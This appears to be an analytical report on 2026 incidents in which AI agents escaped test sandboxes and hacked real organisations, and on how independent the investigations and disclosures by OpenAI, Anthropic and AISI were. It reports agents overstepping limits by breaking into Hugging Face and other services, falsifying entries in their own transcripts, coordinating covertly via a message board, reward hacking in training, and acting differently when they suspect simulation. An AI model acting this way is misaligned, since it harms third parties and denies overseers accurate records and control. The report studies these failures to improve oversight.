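The hacking task was a poor guide to how the models behaved in programming work. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of its hacking runs but never tried to leave the sandbox in its programming runs. Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm less often than Mythos 5.1 but tried to leave the sandbox more often than any other model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, although Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures. Probing a sandbox is less serious than doing severe harm, because it harms nobody by itself. But the programming results are evidence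 against the idea that models try to get past boundaries only when told to attack.

The percentages probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in normal work, because another AI model ran the scenarios and tried to provoke misconduct. The environments were also simulated, and in the hacking task Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after writing that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic concedes that models may be able to recognize its simulations, for example when messages from supposed humans read as if a language model had written them.

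Real internal use avoids that problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its agents use Mythos Preview, an earlier model, more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had found it hard to test long runs with network access in 24 hours. Test conditions can therefore also make a model look safer than it is, especially when the test is much shorter than the tasks the model does in real use.

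During internal use at OpenAI, a model built for long-running tasks posted to public GitHub against its instructions. A single case can't show how often this happens, but a lack of limits doesn't explain this one, because the model had instructions and disregarded them.

#### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This time the attacks took place in simulation.

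In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent, according to figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI calls Astra the better aligned of the two and credits changes that range from the data it first learned from to the way graders scored it in later training. Socket complains that the launch announcement left out the less flattering results from outside tests, in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source projects. The system card did include those results.

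Both tests could be accurate. Astra may keep to a clearly authorised target and still go after third parties when the obvious route fails. OpenAI's 0 per cent is encouraging for one kind of boundary, but neither result is a general measure of how Astra behaves for customers.

#### Anthropic's November paper

Tests that keep the safeguards on can mislead too. Kumari describes a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, which argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so marking the replies one by one would miss the problem. Anthropic recommends simulating the whole conversation and failing the model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

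The paper is mainly about method, so it can't show how often deployed models misbehave. It does give developers less reason to be reassured by a good score on a short test. It also cautions that AI judges can overlook harmful content, for instance by rating an answer safe because it includes a warning. Anthropic's own incident analysis relied heavily on AI graders, which is another reason to treat its exact percentages with care.

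### Changing one condition at a time

The November paper recommends that developers distinguish between observing how a model behaves and testing whether a particular change alters its behaviour. AISI's July test observed behaviour, while most of the evidence about what caused the 2026 incidents comes from testing particular changes.

Findings from tests run without classifiers predict less about filtered products, where the same attempt would often fail. Removing the classifiers doesn't change what the model is inclined to do, and it matters little for internal use where nobody runs the filter. Missing instructions and impossible tasks mostly explain why a model misbehaved. They make misconduct more likely, but deployed models face the same conditions, because customers also leave things out of their prompts and ask for things that can't be done. False belief limits the finding about Anthropic's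 research model to some extent, since clear information stopped the misbehaviour. For Mythos 5, false belief is a partial explanation at best. In an October follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted its supply-chain attack, AISI described the behaviour as "alignment failures".

What remains is to find out how much each condition contributed in AISI's case. Someone would have to run the same challenge in a sealed copy of the internet, give each agent a fresh copy so that it couldn't find another agent's leftovers, and change one condition at a time:

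- The prompt contains the correct instructions, or the faulty ones.
- The prompt states that outside people and services are off limits, or leaves this out.
- The agent has an approved way to give up, or has none.
- The environment contains strong signs that it is real, or strong signs that it is simulated.

The classifiers could run throughout the tests, recording what they would have blocked instead of blocking it. Researchers could then use the same runs to measure what the model tends to do and how much of it the classifiers would have stopped.

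This would take many more runs than AISI had. If one change cut the misconduct rate from 20 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 200 runs with the change and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. AISI ran its challenge 122 times across seven models.

A sealed copy would still be a simulation, and a capable model might notice. Researchers could partly address this by making the copy more convincing in stages. If misconduct fell steadily as the copy became harder to tell from the real internet, the developers would have good evidence that the test exaggerated the danger. If misconduct stayed level, as it did when Anthropic showed Mythos 5 signs that its target was real, the artificial setting would be a poor reason to discount the result.

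## How independent the outside investigations were

Anthropic's replays are the best evidence on why its models misbehaved, but Anthropic designed, ran and published them itself. OpenAI let outsiders study the Hugging Face attack. The outsiders published the terms they worked under along with their findings, so readers can judge how independent they were. They had a good deal of freedom in analysing the evidence, but OpenAI had a large say in what questions they could ask, what evidence they saw and what they could publish.

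### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both on METR's staff, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI didn't pay them but let them use its models free of charge.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to its package store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is wrong about the formal period but close to what the investigators could study.

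The agreement listed seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or intend them for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
- Did the nature of the test, ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehaviour?

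OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble ones METR had proposed publicly the day before the agreement. The agreement left out METR's questions about whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

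The investigators could therefore examine how the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, but not how the training had. Examining the test was fair and useful. The tasks involved existing software, so agents that were stuck often thought of looking for other versions of it in the package store, where they found each other. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from other agents, but following this up was out of scope. An inquiry that can trace misbehaviour to the test but not to the training will tend to support the developers' usual explanation, however careful the investigators are.

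The scope also left OpenAI's own statements as the only source on some questions. The investigators could not assess whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents' access to other outside environments, such as the application on Modal, as limited. The investigators also could not look into whether the research model had contributed to OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data for other models. OpenAI says it stopped training and running models derived from the research model on 25 July, but does not explain what it had been using them for.

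The investigators could not run the research model either, although it accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers had no access. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out the kind of replay that later undermined Anthropic's most encouraging result. For example, one of OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and without the model nobody can test whether it would usually do so.

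### What the extra visits added

The investigators' report would have been much weaker if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

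On 3 August the outside investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data that would show whether they had seen everything relevant. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken substantial extra time.

During the second visit, the investigators checked how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found three. OpenAI later found six in a more thorough search, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity over the two visits. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts they saw by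 searching for signs of the intrusion.

OpenAI ran a simple search for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board's location and brought the investigators back to study the 1,196 it found, rather than letting them publish with a caveat. When they repeated their test on another 100 random messages, this time they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely source of six more. They concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had small pieces missing, they recorded a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

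The fuller data changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. "PHASEONE" on the message board was the name of an agent, usually the one that organised much of the work, but they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they also learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries in their transcripts, which a report based on the first visit would have missed.

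OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers at the company, whom they found forthcoming. But they could only ask for data, not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could check their first transcripts against a second record, the message board, which showed that the transcripts were incomplete. They had no comparable way to check what OpenAI told them about events in May or June.

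The limits on scope also affected the evidence that Wijk and colleagues did have. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the store where it was kept. By then the agents could probably have deleted or edited messages fairly easily. The team thought this was unlikely to have happened, since they saw no successful attempt and little reason for one. But they could not check, because 19 July was outside the agreed dates and they had no transcripts from that day.

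### Using one of the models involved to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Three people could not read them in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI turned off the model's cyber classifiers because these had been interfering with the analysis, and raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

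The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear in a summary that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. When the investigators asked another copy to review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

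Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had. They read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but GPT-5.6 Sol had usually picked out those parts, so reading them was a limited check on its judgement.

The investigators defended their use of AI by writing that a similar investigation without it would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. That is surely right, but the arrangement caused the shortage of time. With several more weeks, people could have read a random sample of transcripts in full and compared their conclusions with the model's. Using another developer's model might also have reduced the risk that the analyst shared the inclinations of the agents it was analysing, although OpenAI would have needed a secure way to run a competitor's model on its confidential data.

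This weakness affects some findings more than others. The investigators could check a quoted message against the board, but explaining why hundreds of agents joined an attack requires interpretation.

### What the redaction statement covers

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. Since almost all their evidence was non-public, this right covered nearly everything they had found. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

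This assurance is valuable. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe the removal, the investigators could have said so in the statement. Readers would then have known that something was missing, though not what it was. They can therefore be fairly confident that redactions did not reverse or seriously weaken the conclusions.

The assurance applies only to what the investigators had seen and concluded. It can't cover evidence that OpenAI never gave them, although OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. It also doesn't mean that the marked redactions are trivial. One removed some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which someone would want to know to understand where the behaviour came from.

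Some redactions also make the analysis harder to check. When an agent's computing environment crashed and reset, part of its transcript could disappear. The investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the message board, but considered this too high and settled on 3 to 4 per cent. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the correction. The difference probably doesn't matter to the main findings, which is all the redaction statement claims.

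OpenAI also influenced the report in ways other than redaction. It sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. Such comments can correct mistakes, and the investigators could presumably decline them, though they could not decline redactions. But a report's emphasis affects what readers remember, and outsiders cannot see what the earlier drafts emphasised.

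### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as the outside report. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. OpenAI had seen the outside report and drew on it, so neither report independently confirms the other. OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI did not report CrowdStrike's findings separately.

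OpenAI covered the subjects that outside investigators could not examine: the months before the attack, its own response, the training and the remedies. The most damaging parts of its account describe warnings it missed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Cyber tests resumed two days later.

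The outside investigators could not examine OpenAI's response, so readers have only the company's account of its own failure. A company concerned only with its reputation would not have published that account, but OpenAI did not explain why the internal team's observation in May had so little effect. It was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI also gave two examples of behavior it had rewarded in training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it used a flaw in the task's set-up to get the original and copied it. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a website that gave it no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had full administrator privileges and used them to change the time. OpenAI also found that during one training run, agents kept communicating without permission at about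 the same rate, but the more significant cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, increased sharply.

This begins to explain the behaviour and goes further than the outsiders could, but it is still difficult to judge. OpenAI's graph of how often agents probed forbidden infrastructure covers "some part of training" in one of the runs that contributed to the research model. Readers cannot tell what happened in the rest of that run or in the others. An investigator with access to the training records could have reported this without revealing any secrets about the method.

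The claims that favour OpenAI need the same kind of checking. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI reports that models became over 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope infrastructure when it ran them with the software and instructions of its released products. It names ChatGPT as the product in one passage and Codex, its programming tool, in another, and does not identify the models it tested. It had locked away the research model by late July, so the result may come from a different model.

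OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but a monitor that catches an incident is easier to build once the incident is known. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That would be a large improvement on its response in June, provided the monitors raise the alert despite weaknesses like those the October stress test exposed.

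#### What OpenAI left out

According to Forlini, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, did not respond when she asked about it, and included no code in its account of the attack. Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems in its own account. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference. OpenAI did quote one early note, in which an agent asked for a missing file, but it made up its example of the more elaborate notes. Readers who want to see what agents wrote to each other have to go to the outside report.

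The prompt is the most important omission. Much of the argument about the AISI test is over what its prompt forbade, and people can have that argument because AISI published the prompt. For the Hugging Face attack, readers have only a description from Wijk and colleagues. By their account, the agents were told to use one specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other route. OpenAI's agents were therefore told more clearly than AISI's that a shortcut was not acceptable, so missing instructions are a weaker excuse for what they did.

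### Whether "independent" is the right word

Critics of the terms say the inquiry should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the evidence and the model used to read most of it, and could cut text from the report. It will also decide whether to invite the same investigators after the next incident.

The investigators do not dispute any of these facts, most of which are public only because they published them. They say they stand by their conclusions despite the constraints, and that OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data. Several of their findings support this. They reported that OpenAI's agents knew the attack was out of scope and had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an investigation meant to exonerate the company would have been unlikely to publish.

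They go further, though, and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI did set one by sharing many raw transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way. But the exercise would be a poor precedent if other companies also copied its two-day plan and its exclusion of training. It is also hard to tell whether their praise was influenced by their worry about discouraging future invitations.

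A harsher criticism is that the investigators should have refused to take part once they realised how much of the story lay outside their scope. The agents' habit of leaving each other notes went back to training runs in May, so the investigators could not explain its origin in an inquiry that effectively began on 7 July. Withdrawing in protest is one of the few sanctions available to an invited investigator, but here it would have left the public with only OpenAI's account and much less information about why the agents attacked. Publishing a limited report and describing its limits was probably the better choice, as long as nobody assumes the investigators found no problems in the areas they didn't examine.

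METR's rule against taking payment addresses only a small part of the problem, because control over the evidence and the text mattered more. The free model use covered a research expense and did not enrich anyone. A useful standard for independence would need to specify who chooses the dates, who selects the transcripts, and whether investigators can pursue leads outside the original questions. It could also require the parties to publish the terms before the findings, so readers would know whether a company had narrowed the scope during the investigation.

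### The reviews for Anthropic and AISI

METR was also to review the incidents in Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models and the incident at AISI. The table compares the plans announced for those reviews with the inquiry at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hugging Face attack | Three incidents in Irregular's tests | AISI's July cyber test |
| Agreed or announced | 29 July | 30 July | 4 August |
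| Scope | OpenAI's dates and seven questions | The three incidents | Still under discussion in August |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, supplied in stages | All | Not settled in August |
| Use of the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model | Sampling access | Not settled in August |
| METR's ties to the organisation | Free model use | Free model use | Receives funding from AISI |

On paper, Anthropic offered better terms than OpenAI. The Record reported that METR's review would include all transcripts, so METR would not have had to work out what fraction it had received. The terms also included sampling access, which is permission to run a model and read its outputs. With both, METR could repeat a run from the point where a model went wrong, as Anthropic later did.

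But in July nobody knew what "all" should include, because Anthropic did not find its fourth incident until August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, it had to scan roughly 481 million transcripts to find the four cases, far more than in its July search. A reviewer who received every transcript from the July search would still have missed the fourth incident. Outsiders can check a company's account of the incidents it has found, but to look for others they need access to the whole archive or a say in how the company searches it.

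#### Irregular's position

Anthropic carried out its July review with Irregular, which was also conducting its own investigation. Irregular's help was valuable because it knew how its test environments worked and how they came to be connected to the internet. But Irregular was also Anthropic's contractor and, as The Next Web notes, had built the evaluations in all four incidents.

Irregular had reason to play down its own mistake and to avoid embarrassing a client. Anthropic had reason to emphasise the test environment over the model, as it did in July. Their interests conflicted over how much to blame the set-up, which is some protection against a one-sided account, but neither had much to gain from judging the model harshly. So although Irregular's work could help explain the breaches, it could not provide the independent check that METR was supposed to supply.

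The Record asked both companies whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had been in touch. Neither responded. As a contractor facing possible claims, Irregular has good reason to be careful about what it says, and it would probably need its customers' consent to give a full account. Such an account would be useful because Irregular had tested models from OpenAI and Meta in environments with similar faults. It may be able to compare how different developers' models behaved under the same conditions, which none of the developers can do from its own records.

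#### A funder under review

AISI is a public body with no model to sell, so it had less reason than a developer to excuse the agents, though it had an interest in defending its own test design. In August, it announced that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and that the two were still working out the scope.

Because AISI helps to fund METR, METR would be judging one of its funders. The review could still be fair, and AISI had already been more open about its part in the incident than the developers were about theirs. But METR's usual safeguard against financial influence would not apply. Adding a second reviewer with no funding from AISI would be a cheap remedy.

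### Earlier outside reviews

The inquiry at OpenAI looks better when compared with earlier outside reviews. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. METR considered the results of capability tests, an alignment audit and trials with "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Anthropic also gave METR existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

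This privileged access allowed METR to challenge Anthropic's reasoning, but METR was assessing the company's argument that its models posed little risk, not reconstructing a particular event. Documents and interviews mostly convey what a company already believes about its models, while raw transcripts can contain behaviour that nobody at the company has noticed, as happened with the falsified entries at OpenAI.

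In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models with their own safety evaluations. A rival developer has the expertise to find faults, and its business doesn't depend on pleasing the company it tests. But it has a commercial interest in the result, and testing a public model reveals little about how its developer trained it or what the developer's internal agents do. In 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders the written reasoning of an unreleased model after a real attack, which neither arrangement had done.

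### Investigators already in the building

One of the main problems for Wijk and colleagues was that they arrived late, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and four days after it shut down the research model. They then had to spend much of their time finding out which data existed and what was missing from it. Embedded evaluators, who began work at Anthropic in October and for whom OpenAI signed agreements in November, could solve this problem. With an employee's access, they would already be familiar with the records. They might also have heard about the message board in May, or asked in July whether it was wise to restart the tests.

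Evaluators who work inside a company are not necessarily free to publish what they find. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's study of the company's pace of development. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also come to share their assumptions, or hesitate to embarrass people they work with. These risks are smaller for visiting investigators, though they too depend on the company to invite them back.

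An investigation's independence therefore depends largely on whether embedded evaluators need the company's permission to open an inquiry when something goes wrong. If they do, the company can still choose the dates and the questions. Evaluators who can begin on their own authority could preserve the evidence and run the model involved before anyone restricts access to it.

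## When developers disclose and what it costs them

Investigators, whether they visit a company or work there, can only study incidents that someone has noticed. In 2026, noticing an incident sometimes took months. The table gives the date of each step from the model's activity to the public announcement. A dash marks a step with no established date, and delays are shown as ranges where a company has named only a month.

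| Case | Activity | Who noticed | Developer knew | Affected parties told | Public told | Delay until developer knew | Delay from knowing to publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI separately | 20 July | Hugging Face found it itself | 21 July by OpenAI, the week before by Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached) | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
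| AISI's test (OpenAI's model) | From 25 July | AISI, 28 July | 3 August | By 4 August | 4 August | Up to 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | – | Irregular | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | – | 6 days |
| Meta's model at Irregular | – | – | – | – | By September | – | – |
| Google's Gemini | May | – | – | – | September | – | – |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | 10 September | – | – | – |
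| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 6 to 8 months | 9 to 39 days |

In all four cases for which the table gives both delays, the developer took longer to learn of the activity than to publish it. This is some evidence that developers don't routinely withhold such findings for months. But most of the discovery dates come from the developers, and the table omits incidents that are still secret. One incident stayed secret until early September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* adds that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the case until Reuters made it public.

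The Australian government waited longer to learn of an incident than any other affected party whose dates are known. An AI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The date the developer found out is missing, and it matters most for judging the developer. If it found out in early September, its monitoring was poor but it gave prompt notice, whereas if it found out in June, it waited more than two months to tell the government.

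### What prompted each disclosure

Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI had linked its own agents to it. Once it had, OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face was already investigating. OpenAI also had little choice about disclosing the AISI test, since AISI published its own account on the same day. Google confirmed its May incident only after a press report, three to five months after Gemini broke into the three companies. Meta's confirmation also reached the public through the press.

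Anthropic's posts of July and September come closest to voluntary disclosure. None of the victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, and no journalist appears to have been investigating. But a rival's announcement prompted the first post, and preparations for an outside review led to the second.

OpenAI's statement about Irregular is harder to classify. OpenAI was not the only party that knew about the incident, and Anthropic had five days earlier named Irregular as the source of a faulty test environment, so silence would have been risky. But OpenAI published within a week of hearing about the incident.

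A later case shows that telling the affected party does not always lead to a public announcement. Without human authorisation, Claude got around a paywall in the US state of Georgia to collect aggregate vote counts for a statistics project. According to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State's Voter Data*, Anthropic told the Georgia secretary of state's office and the White House about three weeks before Axios reported the incident on 25 October. Trump administration officials urged the state office to disclose it, a source told Axios, but the office did not. An organisation whose systems let an agent in may also be embarrassed, so developers can't always rely on it to inform the public. Anthropic could have announced the incident itself, but going against the wishes of a state election office would have been risky too.

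### How one disclosure led to the next

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic says this prompted it to review its own hacking tests, starting two days later. It looked for the problem OpenAI had described, a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed. It alerted the contractor Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about another incident involving an OpenAI model. The timing suggests that Anthropic's warning helped Irregular find this incident, since the fault was in the same testing environment. If so, OpenAI's first disclosure indirectly led to the discovery of another incident involving its own models.

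Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews. A company that has just reported its own incidents has a good reason to want this, because its record looks worse if other labs appear to have had none. The request was still useful, because Irregular's other customers now knew to check that contractor's environments.

OpenAI's first announcement was incomplete. It described one of the models involved as a "pre-release model", which a reader might have taken for OpenAI's next product. A week later, the company clarified that this was an internal research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. It also disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and into a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI said it would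 keep notifying the owners of those services directly. It had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and it seems to have considered private notice enough for smaller cases. That may also explain why it did not mention the German wiki. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) notes that OpenAI has pointed to the lack of a standard for reporting such incidents.

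#### Anthropic's fourth incident

Anthropic's July review was fast partly because the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the omission on its haste to make the incidents public. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened*, staff found the missing transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material to share with METR.

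The January incident was the first of the four, which all happened in tests by the same partner with the same kind of misconfigured internet connection. If anyone had read the transcript at the time, Anthropic and Irregular might have closed the connection before the other three happened. The delay therefore probably harmed people who had nothing to do with the first incident.

Anthropic's wider search afterwards found no further incident of equal or greater severity, though it may have found lesser ones. The case is a good argument for bringing in outside reviewers, who can help even before they examine anything, since Anthropic found its own mistake by preparing for their visit. It also shows a drawback of disclosing quickly. If Anthropic had waited until it had checked everything, however, the victims of the first three incidents would have had to wait too. Anthropic could have avoided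 most of the problem by publishing early and saying that its search was unfinished.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have argued that companies will disclose nearly everything voluntarily. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) describe a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. Sellers of the best products will prove their quality, because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. The average quality among the silent sellers then falls, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst sellers are silent, so buyers can treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

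The same reasoning applies to a review of old transcripts. Suppose five developers have each read all of theirs. One found no incidents, and the others found one, two, three and four. Outsiders know the five numbers but not which developer has which, and every developer wants outsiders to think its number is low.

Suppose five companies have had zero, one, two, three and four incidents. If nobody publishes, outsiders will expect each company to have had the average, two. The companies with zero and one therefore gain by publishing. The average among the other three is then three, so the company with two publishes as well. That raises the average of the remaining two to 3.5, so the company with three also publishes. Only the company with four stays silent, and outsiders can work out its number.

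The argument depends on outsiders knowing that every company has looked for incidents. In July 2026 they didn't know this. Anthropic, for example, did not start looking until 23 July. Outsiders can't tell a company that hasn't looked yet from one that has found several incidents and decided to say nothing.

### When outsiders cannot tell who has looked

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if outsiders are unsure whether a company has any information, a company with bad news can pass for one with no news by staying silent. A company that has no information can't easily prove it.

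Suppose now that there are 100 developers, with the same five numbers of incidents equally common among them, and that only 50 have read their transcripts. Outsiders expect two incidents from a company that has not looked. Of the 50 that have, 20 found three or four. If those 20 keep quiet, the silent group consists of 70 companies, and its average is

(50 × 2 + 20 × 3.5) ÷ 70 ≈ 2.4 incidents.

A company that found two incidents still does better by publishing, since outsiders would otherwise assume 2.4. Companies that found three or four do better by saying nothing, because outsiders then assume the same 2.4 that they assume for a company that has never looked. The worst records therefore stay hidden, and companies that haven't looked come under more suspicion than they deserve.

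Silence hurts a company more as more companies are known to have checked for incidents. If 90 of the 100 have checked, and only the 18 with four incidents keep quiet, the average among silent companies, including the 10 that haven't checked, rises to about 3.3. A company with three incidents now gains by publishing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts probably had a similar effect. After July it was harder to believe that a major developer had never checked whether its models had reached the internet during a test, especially if it was a customer of Irregular.

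#### The incentive not to look

So far the example assumes that publishing harms a company only through what outsiders learn. Suppose instead that publishing one or more incidents also brings headlines that do as much damage as one extra incident. Suppose also that a company can't keep an incident secret once it finds one, because it has to warn the victims and the story gets out. Outsiders then conclude that a silent company hasn't looked, and they expect two incidents from it. A company that looks also averages two incidents but has a four-in-five chance of the headlines, which raises its expected damage to the equivalent of 2.8 incidents, so it is better off not looking.

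The example uses invented numbers to illustrate the worry that a duty to disclose can discourage companies from searching their transcripts for misbehavior. Real companies have other reasons to read them, such as protecting people and fixing their models.

One remedy is for companies to disclose their searches for incidents, so that outsiders can fault those that don't look. Anthropic did some of this by publishing how many transcripts it had reviewed, and METR and AISI also announced that they had gone back over old tests. Such an announcement is informative even if the search finds nothing, because the company's silence about further incidents is then better evidence that there were none.

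Companies can search transcripts well or badly. As Anthropic's July search showed, a large transcript count reveals little about how the transcripts were chosen or how carefully they were read. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that whatever a seller discloses is true. In September, Anthropic withdrew claims in its July post about what Claude believed, so even a voluntary disclosure may need checking.

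### Headlines

A developer that reports its own incident gives the press a negative story about itself. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) appeared the morning after Anthropic's post and described it as the second disclosure of its kind by a major lab that month. Google's models had broken into three companies in May, but Google received no such coverage until September.

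Anthropic also received some praise for its disclosure. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan it was encouraging that Anthropic had reviewed its tests proactively and disclosed the findings quickly. However, he was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

Developers don't always keep the credit for disclosing a problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, published in October, describes the four incidents as not previously disclosed, but Anthropic had published three of them on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September. The New Republic likewise describes a company "forced to disclose" its model's behaviour in the Georgia case, although Anthropic had told state officials and the White House weeks before. Companies have less reason to come forward if readers can't tell whether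 they did so or were caught by journalists.

### Investors

Anthropic and OpenAI made their disclosures after filing confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Nolan wrote in July that both listings could be under threat. In the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said the more immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for the companies' ability to grow.

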